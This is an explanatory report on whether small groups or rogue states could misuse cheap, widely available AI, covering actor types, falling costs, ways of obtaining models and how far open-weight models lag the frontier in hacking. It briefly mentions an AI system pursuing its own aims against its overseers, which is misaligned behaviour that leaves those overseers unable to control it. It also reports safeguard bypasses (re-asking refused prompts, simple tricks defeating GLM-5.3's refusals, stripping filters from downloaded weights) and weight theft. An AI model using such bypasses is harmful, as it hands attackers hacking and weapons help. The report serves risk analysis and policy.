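# Could small groups or rogue states misuse widely available AI, now and decades from now?

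## What does it mean for a small actor or a rogue state to misuse AI?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, as some fraudsters, hackers and propagandists already do. A handful of wealthy companies build the most capable systems, but their capabilities tend to become cheaper over time and reach many more people, some of whom mean harm. The concern about small actors is that a gang, a poor government or even one person might then do damage that once took the resources of a major power.

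Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They admit that the concept is political, since people disagree about what counts as harm. For example, a government that uses face recognition to track a minority will call it policing. The gravest cases involving small actors are less disputed: weapons meant to kill large numbers of people, and attacks on the computer systems that hospitals, banks and power grids depend on.

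### The actors

A small actor is an individual or group without the resources of a state, such as a teenager with a laptop or a ransomware gang that pays its members. Small states are a separate category because they differ from these actors in more than size.

| | Lone individual | Criminal or terrorist group | Small or isolated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Personal savings | Thousands of dollars for most terrorist plots, millions for the largest gangs | A national budget, squeezed by sanctions |
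| Skill | Whatever one person knows | Members can specialise | Can train specialists and keep them for a career |
| Patience | Usually short, with rare exceptions | Criminals want quick returns; ideological groups may plan for years | Decades |
| Territory | None | Usually none, though some insurgents hold land | Its own, with its own police and laboratories |
| Exposure to retaliation | Arrest, which means little to someone who expects to die | Arrest, or a military campaign that destroys the group | Sanctions, war, the fall of the government |

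The cost of an attack is only loosely related to the damage it does. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis from Tsinghua University, lists what past attackers spent, in 2026 dollars. The stabbing of the British politician Stephen Timms in 2010 cost at most $75. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people.

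Zhang also points out that real actors are strong in some respects and weak in others. A radicalised microbiology student with access to a university laboratory has knowledge and months to work, but hardly any money. A five-person criminal group may be well funded and good with AI tools, yet know little about its target and want its payoff within a week. AI would help the student plan and help the group learn about its target, so "moderately capable" is a poor description of both.

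A state differs from a small group mainly in having territory. It can run a laboratory or a hacking unit there for decades, beyond the reach of foreign police. But its enemies can bomb or blockade that territory, and its rulers have a great deal to lose. Torres (2016) argues in *Who would destroy the world?* that North Korea's leaders, so far as they are rational, will avoid an all-out nuclear exchange because worldwide crop failures would undermine their own control. Terrorist organisations also risk retaliation that could destroy them, as *AI Integrity* (2026) notes, and domestic terrorists face prosecution. These risks deter attackers less when nobody can quickly identify them, which is one reason hacking has suited North Korea.

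"Rogue state" is a disputed political label that American officials used in the 1990s for Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, found no objective criteria behind it. Anthony Lake, a former national security adviser, came closest to defining it when he described nations that "exhibit a chronic inability to engage constructively with the outside world". The label was also applied selectively. The foreign-policy scholar Robert Litwak complained in a 2001 newspaper commentary, reprinted in the University of Vermont's *CRITIQUE/ROGUE STATE TALK*, that Washington left Syria off the list for the sake of the Middle East peace process, although Syria had weapons of mass destruction and had sponsored terrorism. The State Department switched to "states of concern" in June 2000, and Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, welcomed the change, calling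 the old term "of dubious analytical utility".

The term survived anyway. Atlantic Council's *Kroenig published in The Wall Street Journal on rogue states* (2026) shows a Washington analyst using it without apology, and Small Wars Journal's *Is the United States Drifting Toward Rogue State Perception?* (2026) applies it to the United States itself. Without its political connotations, the term can usefully describe a government that defies international rules and sanctions while keeping firm control at home. North Korea fits however the definition is read. Firm control at home distinguishes a rogue state from a failed one.

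### Motive, ability and opportunity

An attack needs motive, ability and opportunity. Motive is the wish to do that particular harm. Ability is the skill and equipment to do it. Opportunity means having a target within reach, a supplier who will sell the materials, and enough time before anyone notices. The September 11 hijackers had modest skills and found an opening in airline security. Aum Shinrikyo had motive, money and years to work, but fell short on ability.

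AI mainly changes what a would-be attacker is able to do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the ability to kill on a large scale and the wish to do so seldom occur in the same person. Someone who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined temperament, and so has much to lose. Exceptions such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs for 17 years, are rare. Amodei fears that AI will give the expert's ability to the "disturbed loner" who already has the motive.

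The effect on opportunity looks smaller. A chatbot can speed up research on a target, but someone still has to obtain the ingredients. Anderljung and Hazell point out that controls on chemical weapons mostly restrict chemicals rather than information. At least one disturbing case bears on motive. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had discussed with a chatbot "girlfriend" his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article in the West Point journal *CTC Sentinel*, recounts the case but maintains that people become terrorists through messy social processes, which technology may assist but rarely causes.

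The same article questions whether terrorists have the ability to misuse AI effectively. It argues that they like tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. The Provisional IRA, for example, timed its bombs with a Swiss device made to remind motorists that their parking was about to expire. According to the article, generative AI has so far made terrorists' propaganda and research more efficient without giving them much that is new, and making a weapon from a pathogen would still require skills that few of them have.

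Amodei concedes that a biological attack could infect the attacker and might take months of work, which requires more patience than most disturbed people have. But he calls this "very flimsy protection" because ideological terrorists do sometimes show such patience. The two sides are partly talking about different people. The *CTC Sentinel* article describes the typical terrorist, and the historical record supports it. Amodei worries about a single exception, and the record is less informative about that person because past exceptions mostly lacked the means. Torres helps identify who the exceptions might be. Most terrorists want a homeland or a revolution, which requires survivors. The people to worry about are apocalyptic believers and those who, like some school shooters, simply want to kill as many people as possible before they die.

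### Models and who can run them

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, computers repeatedly run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, measure how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Running the trained model means giving it new inputs without changing the weights.

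Training a model and using one both take compute (processing power), but in very different amounts. Zhang puts the main training of a leading model in his top cost band, above $10 million. In spring 2026, a single specialised chip of the sort that runs large models cost about $40,000, and a basic subscription to a leading company's model cost $20 a month. The developer pays for training once, and everyone after that pays only for use. Richer attackers still have an advantage over poorer ones using the same model, because Zhang cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when they had a larger budget.

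How people access a model matters as much as its price. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send requests to it, so the developer can watch for abuse, tighten the filters or cut off a customer. Misuse still happens, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors using the company's closed models. But because the models were closed, Anthropic was in a position to notice and stop them.

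An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Researchers and small companies benefit greatly from this, but the developer permanently loses control of the model. No one can recall the copies, and users can privately remove the safeguards through further training. Anderljung and Hazell report that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion just by deleting a few lines of code. The US government agency NTIA describes intermediate options, such as releasing weights only to vetted researchers. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can also run and modify them.

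The research organisation RAND defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. The frontier therefore moves as models improve, whereas a fixed capability is a set level of ability.

Suppose that this year only two or three companies have a model that can find a serious, previously unknown flaw in a widely used program. This is plausible, since by April 2026 Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from public release because of what it might do in cybersecurity. A year or two later, a much cheaper model can find the same kind of flaw, and after that so can a model that anyone can download. By then the frontier models can find subtler flaws, or fix flaws by the thousands. A hacker with the downloaded model may be as far behind the leading companies as ever, but can now do what only those companies could do before.

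Which of those facts matters depends on the target. A hospital that never updates its software is as vulnerable to the old capability as it was when the capability was rare. A bank may be safe from it if its engineers have used newer models to find and fix security flaws first. People facing weapons that act on the human body are more like the hospital, because their bodies can't be updated the way software can.

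In the cases so far, the model does what its user wants. Amodei treats the opposite case, an AI system that pursues its own aims against the wishes of the people in charge, as a separate danger, and most of the research on it concerns the large developers. The danger involves small actors only if someone careless trains a model badly, or removes the safeguards from a downloaded one, gives it access to the internet and money, and loses control of it. Torres calls deliberate misuse "agential terror" and accidents of this kind "agential error". Wide access increases the number of people who could make such an error, including many with no wish to hurt anyone.

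### From Bill Joy to the present

The worry is older than current AI. People still quote the version in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons had tended to need large programmes. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, he argued, would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and their products could copy themselves. He warned that this would put what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" within reach of individuals and small groups.

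Joy oversimplified when he wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Research summarised by Zhang found that past weapons programmes were held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire at the bench and do not write down. Tacit knowledge is also why AI has revived the argument. A novice cannot find out from a library why yesterday's attempt failed, but Amodei is concerned that a model could explain it and guide the novice over weeks or months, as technical support talks a customer through a repair.

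For some years, only philosophers and scholars of catastrophic risk discussed such misuse. Torres complained in 2016 that they had studied the weapons and neglected the people who might use them. In 2019, Nick Bostrom put forward the vulnerable world hypothesis, that some future invention might ruin civilisation by default. Then language models became useful, and companies had to decide what to release. Publishing policies on severe risks became common among developers after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhang counted twelve by April 2026, nearly all with thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for hacking. Many describe potential attackers only vaguely, but the policy from the company Magic is unusually exact, specifying a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute.

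In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reported that leading developers and government AI institutes treat an AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. In December, Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) reported interviews in which former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram said they had begun using AI years earlier. Amodei worries "substantially more" about powerful governments and companies than about loners.

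The risk of misuse depends on how far ahead one looks. The dangerous capabilities that matter over the next few years mostly exist already in some company's model, or nearly do. Laboratories, chips and governments will be much like today's, but it is unclear how fast the capabilities will spread and who will get to use them first. Several decades from now, today's rarest capabilities could have been common for a long time, alongside others that nobody has yet. Small risks also accumulate over time. Amodei would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years. Over several decades, the cumulative risk has far longer to grow, though defenders also have longer to work.

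## Why does an AI capability become cheaper and spread?

Chips and training methods keep improving, so the cost of building a model with any fixed capability falls each year. The same improvements also let the richest developers build a better model for the same money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses both effects in one short formula.

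### From money to performance

Let i be the money that a developer spends on compute for one training run. Hardware prices determine how many arithmetic operations that money buys, which gives the compute budget b:

b = f_h(i)

The developer's algorithms, meaning the whole recipe for training, determine how good a model comes out of those operations. This gives the performance p:

p = f_a(b)

Substituting the first line into the second gives performance as a function of money:

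p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word of a text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving a programming problem. Performance rises fairly smoothly with spending, but a capability may appear suddenly once performance passes some level, and developers have trouble predicting that level.

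Both functions improve over time. Better chips raise f_h, and Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms raise f_a. In image recognition, they halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The cost of training a model to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

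On a graph of performance against spending, the curve slopes upwards because more money buys a better model. When f_h or f_a improves, the whole curve rises. A developer who spends the same amount as before then gets a better model, which is the performance effect. A developer who only wants the same performance as before can pay less for it, which is the access effect. Because the same shift produces both effects, progress that brings a capability within reach of small actors normally moves the frontier as well.

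*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that, for language models, hardware improves about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold. These gains multiply, so a dollar spent on training buys nearly four times as much each year. If we round that to four, a level of performance that costs $400 million to reach now will cost $100 million in a year and $25 million in two.

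### Three budgets

Pilz and colleagues apply the formula to three actors whose budgets stay constant: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At time 0, none of them can train a model with some capability X. The large investor can at time 1, the company at time 2, and the individual at time 3. Heim and Pilz's summary of the work, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, illustrates the large investor's continued lead with a still more dangerous capability, Y, which the investor already has by the time the company reaches X.

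The original steps have no dates, but the fourfold rate can roughly illustrate the timing. Suppose that X costs $400 million at the start, and that the large investor has $100 million, the company $5 million and the individual $10,000. The large investor reaches X after one year, the company after a little over three, and the individual after between seven and eight. By the time the individual reaches X, the large investor's $100 million buys performance that would have cost about $4 trillion at the start. The individual's budget is still 10,000 times smaller, but what matters to a target such as the hospital that never updates its software is that the individual can now do X.

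### What widens the lead, and what narrows it

The three-actor case falsely assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits from new methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Correcting these assumptions would shift its results in different directions.

The largest AI budgets are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. These figures cover more than training, so training budgets may be growing at a different rate. But even if a developer's training budget only doubles each year, the ratio of its budget to that of a rival whose budget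 stays the same will grow eightfold in three years.

Secrecy could also widen the lead. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of its GPT-2 model in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected such secrecy to keep new methods mostly within the leading companies, with the methods spreading through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff who change employers.

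In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of training compute, methods shared across the industry, and each company's own advantages. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The training compute of the best model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared methods made compute only 7.5 times as effective.

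Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold, with company secrets and shared progress contributing about equally. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Secret methods therefore seem to explain only a small part of the leaders' advantage. They matter more to someone trying to reproduce an existing capability cheaply, as most small actors would want to do.

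When performance nears a ceiling, the leaders gain little from spending more, so others can catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have barely improved them since. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued that something similar will happen to language models in general. Because each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before, they expect models built on small budgets to eventually come close to the best.

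A year later, the same researchers and two new colleagues concluded that this depends on how one measures a capability (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares two developers who both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but only one of whom keeps raising its budget. The compute effectively available to them, C, therefore grows as a^t for the poorer developer and b^t for the richer, with b greater than a. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, the performance gap must shrink to zero, because both developers approach the same limit. If it has no limit, then under mild conditions the gap disappears only when performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which grows so slowly that squaring C adds only a constant to it.

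A poorer developer catches up with a richer one on the share of test questions its model answers correctly, because that share can't exceed 100%. But the richer developer can stay ahead indefinitely on the length of the job a model can finish without supervision, which has no such limit. The difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy looks small as a test score, but the more accurate model fails only one-tenth as often. By one standard estimate, even halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

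Harmful uses differ in a similar way. A phishing email only has to fool its reader, and a model that already writes like a native speaker has little room for improvement. Finding a software flaw before the defender's model does is a contest, and Pilz and colleagues point out that a slight edge in a contest can bring a disproportionate reward. The leaders' advantage should therefore last longer in finding software flaws than in writing phishing emails, and it offers less protection wherever an attacker needs only to pass a fixed threshold.

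The third assumption no longer holds once a model's weights are published. After Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, nobody needed Meta's budget to obtain the model. In the three-actor case, the individual no longer has to wait until time 3, because he can get X on the day that anyone who has it publishes it.

### How fast the price of using AI is falling

Most recent measurements concern the price of using a model rather than the cost of training one. They generally rely on benchmarks, which are standard tests with scored answers. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reported Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, the researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score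 at each point in time.

One of the five is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for an average of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about one seven-hundredth of the price.

The rate of decline varies widely around this average. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors arrive. Prices can also fall unevenly. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs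 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, barely changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) estimates a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year and breaks it down by cause. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 5.3-fold a year overall and 4.6-fold for open-weight models alone. Any company can offer open-weight models, so competition should already have removed most of the profit from their price. The paper therefore uses the difference between the two rates to estimate the effect of growing competition. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.4-fold of the remaining decline, which leaves a little over 3-fold for better algorithms.

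The two estimates are closer than they look. Gundlach and colleagues used prices from April 2024 to November 2025, so they missed the steep early drop in 2023 and the drops in mid-2026. They fitted a trend through all the models that improved on earlier ones in price or score, whereas Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach each score. The rate also depends on difficulty, with prices falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The margins of error are wide too. On a mathematics test, Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate was 11.7-fold, with a 90% confidence interval from 5 to 26.

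*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower figure, with prices adjusted for quality falling only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's index uses a different measure, the posted price per token (a word or piece of a word) across the whole market, and an attacker has no reason to pay the market average. The results still give some grounds for caution, because even the cheapest reasonably capable models in the data fell in price by only 37% to 57% a year per token, and the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. Zhu also could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, although the data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result.

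Suppose a task costs $1,000,000 to run today, perhaps because thousands of copies of a model must search a large body of software for flaws. The table shows what the task would cost later if each rate held.

| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | $77,000 | $5,900 | $455 |
| 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure) | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
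| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure) | $200,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| 40% (Zhu, market average per token) | $600,000 | $360,000 | $216,000 |

At any of the first three rates, a task that only a company or a government could afford becomes affordable for a criminal gang in two years and for many individuals in three. Using 5-fold instead of 13-fold shifts the date by a year or two. Only the market average would change the conclusion, and it reflects what buyers pay when they don't shop around. A bigger uncertainty is whether the cost of an attack falls as fast as the cost of answering exam questions. Real work involves failed attempts, checking and obstacles that multiple-choice tests don't include, and Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy.

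The best available performance, however, is getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-setting models are larger and generate much more text as they reason. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of o3. An attacker who needs the best performance therefore faces rising costs, even as last year's best becomes much cheaper.

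### Why running costs are not training costs

The 13-fold figure is the yearly fall in the price of getting answers from an already trained model. Applying it to training greatly understates the cost. If training costs also fell 13-fold a year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $45,000 to reproduce after three years, which a determined individual might afford. At the actual training rate of fourfold a year, it would cost about $1.6 million, which rules out nearly everyone except companies, governments and the richest gangs.

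Better algorithms seem to reduce the costs of training and running a model at about the same rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate of 3.2-fold a year for running a model, close to the rate for training. But the price of running a model also falls for reasons that don't make training one from scratch cheaper. For example, competitors cut their profit margins, and a company that has spent heavily to train a small, efficient model can sell access to it for almost nothing.

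Small users depend on other people's investment for cheaper AI. Zhu found that the posted price of a given model falls only about 7% a year. Almost all the improvement in what users get for their money came from new models that offered more for a similar price, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano in 2025. If developers stopped releasing such models, anyone running the existing ones would still benefit from cheaper chips and better software for running them, but would lose the main source of improvement.

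Zhu warns that list prices may also be far from what the service costs to provide, because some pricing is subsidised or strategic. A small actor who rents a model benefits from any subsidy. One who runs a downloaded model pays for the hardware and electricity, so the 4.6-fold decline for open-weight models is probably a better guide to their costs than the 13-fold figure.

### Five ways to get a capability

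A small actor can rent access to a model, download one, copy one from its answers, steal one or train one. Only the last normally requires a compute cluster, which is many specialised chips wired together to work on a single job.

| Route | What the actor needs | What the actor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Renting | An account and a little money | The developer's current model, under the developer's supervision |
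| Downloading | A good graphics card for small models, a server for large ones | An open-weight model to keep and alter |
| Copying from outputs | A great many answers from a stronger model, a weaker model to train, modest compute | Part of the stronger model's ability |
| Stealing weights | A way past the developer's security, then servers | The stolen model, at or near the frontier |
| Training | A cluster, data, engineers, usually millions of dollars | Whatever the budget allows |

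Renting is the cheapest way to use a frontier model, and renters benefit from every price cut. Some companies also let customers train a rented model further on their own examples, without handing over the weights.

Downloading a model gives up some performance in return for privacy and permanent access. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. A gaming computer can therefore run something close to last year's best. Larger open-weight models need a server with several specialised chips, which users can rent by the hour. Someone who can't train a model from scratch can still retrain a downloaded one for a particular purpose, at a small fraction of the original cost.

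In distillation, someone copies some of a strong model's abilities by sending it thousands or millions of questions, saving the answers, and training a weaker model to produce similar ones. The strong model's developer has already paid for the expensive part, which was finding out how to produce good answers. The weaker model learns best what the questions covered and may be poor at everything else, but that need not matter to someone who wants a single capability. People can distill a closed model this way without seeing its weights.

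Developers use the same technique among their own models, which makes the efficiency figures harder to interpret. Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" among the advantages that let some companies train small models with little compute. When a small model has learned from a large one, its training compute excludes the compute used to train the teacher. So some of the huge fall in the compute needed for a fixed score may come from learning from larger models, which a small actor without a teacher could not do.

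Theft provides the most capability at once, because the thief gets a finished model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, even one that its developer has decided not to release. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as the most likely to try, since few individuals have the skills to break into a well-defended company. The thief must then run the model, which takes expensive servers for the largest models, and must break in again to get the developer's later improvements. But once a stolen copy circulates, other people can get the model without the skills needed to steal it.

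Training is out of reach for most small actors, even those with money. Pilz and colleagues note that large training runs also require talented researchers and enough good data. Specialised models can be an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Some models that would help design a pathogen may need similarly little compute, so the budgets of leading language-model companies can be a misleading guide to who could build biological models.

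A group can also combine these routes. It might download an open-weight model, improve it with answers from a rented one, and run the result on a hired server, all without owning a data centre. Each step depends on somebody else having built and offered something, which a developer or government can try to withhold. Training one's own model depends least on what the leading developers choose to share. It gets cheaper as long as chips and published methods keep improving, even if the leading companies keep every model to themselves. This is why Heim and Pilz expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually even when developers restrict access. But a small actor that wants a general-purpose model will usually get one much sooner by one of the other four routes.

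## How soon does a frontier capability reach anyone who wants it?

Few small actors will ever train a model, so the most important date for them is when someone publishes the weights of a good enough one. Estimates from 2026 suggest that a capability reaches the best open-weight models, which need a server, two to ten months after it first appears in a frontier model. It probably takes closer to a year to reach models that run on a gaming computer.

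### Hacking

The most detailed measurements concern hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models.

One set of tests consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

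AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and on average got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. From the two kinds of test, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

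The open-weight models were also much cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The narrow tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro solved every time cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, so someone who waited five months could get the same result for about one forty-fifth of the price.

Safeguards barely slowed the testers. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break into a system. Anyone who runs the model on their own server can also remove the refusals.

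AISI warned that it could not predict from its July result whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that closed models had made in April with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they soon did. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported in September that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 capable. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes how the model turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

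The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new and better-protected simulated networks, the model matched Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June. That is a lag of about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Neither model completed the hardest network.

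### General ability

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four months overall, using its own index of scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. They then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

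Because the index scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the data. They considered a closed model "not significantly better" than an open-weight one if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of those recalculations. If they had counted an open-weight model as caught up only when its score was higher, the lag would have been six months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a shorter lag using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so it is shortest on the day of a release. Epoch AI's average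 also counts the time between releases.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, gives a longer estimate. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same, with scores usually set five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached them 4.3 months later. It found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

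| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026 | Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, averaged over five months | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
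| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, on a single day | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 (private) |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher measured. Fasano and colleagues asked when an open-weight model could first complete one specific task, building a full exploit unaided. Barry asked when the best closed models were last at GLM-5.3's overall level in hacking. A model can pass the first test while still falling short of Mythos Preview overall, which may be why Anthropic's interval is a month or two shorter. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

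It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's later estimate of the general lag, four months, was slightly higher than the three months it measured in October 2025. The LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1, and has grown since. All these estimates give the age of the closed models that today's best open-weight models can match. A government worried about a new closed model wants to know when an open-weight model will match it, which nobody can measure in advance.

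### A server or a gaming card

The open-weight models with the shortest lags are far too big for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even compressed to about half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of nearly fifty top-of-the-range gaming cards. CAISI ran the smaller GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. A criminal gang could do the same, but the rental company would have a record of the customer and might notice something suspicious.

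A model on a gaming card leaves no such record. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on one card, costing under $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. To decide which models qualified, its researchers added up what has to fit in the card's memory:

memory = weights + working memory for the text + overhead

A compressed model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes. The text it processes needs another 6.6 gigabytes and overhead needs 2, so the total just fits on a graphics card sold as having 32 gigabytes. The average lag behind the frontier was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's general index, 7.4 months on the science exam GPQA Diamond, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer.

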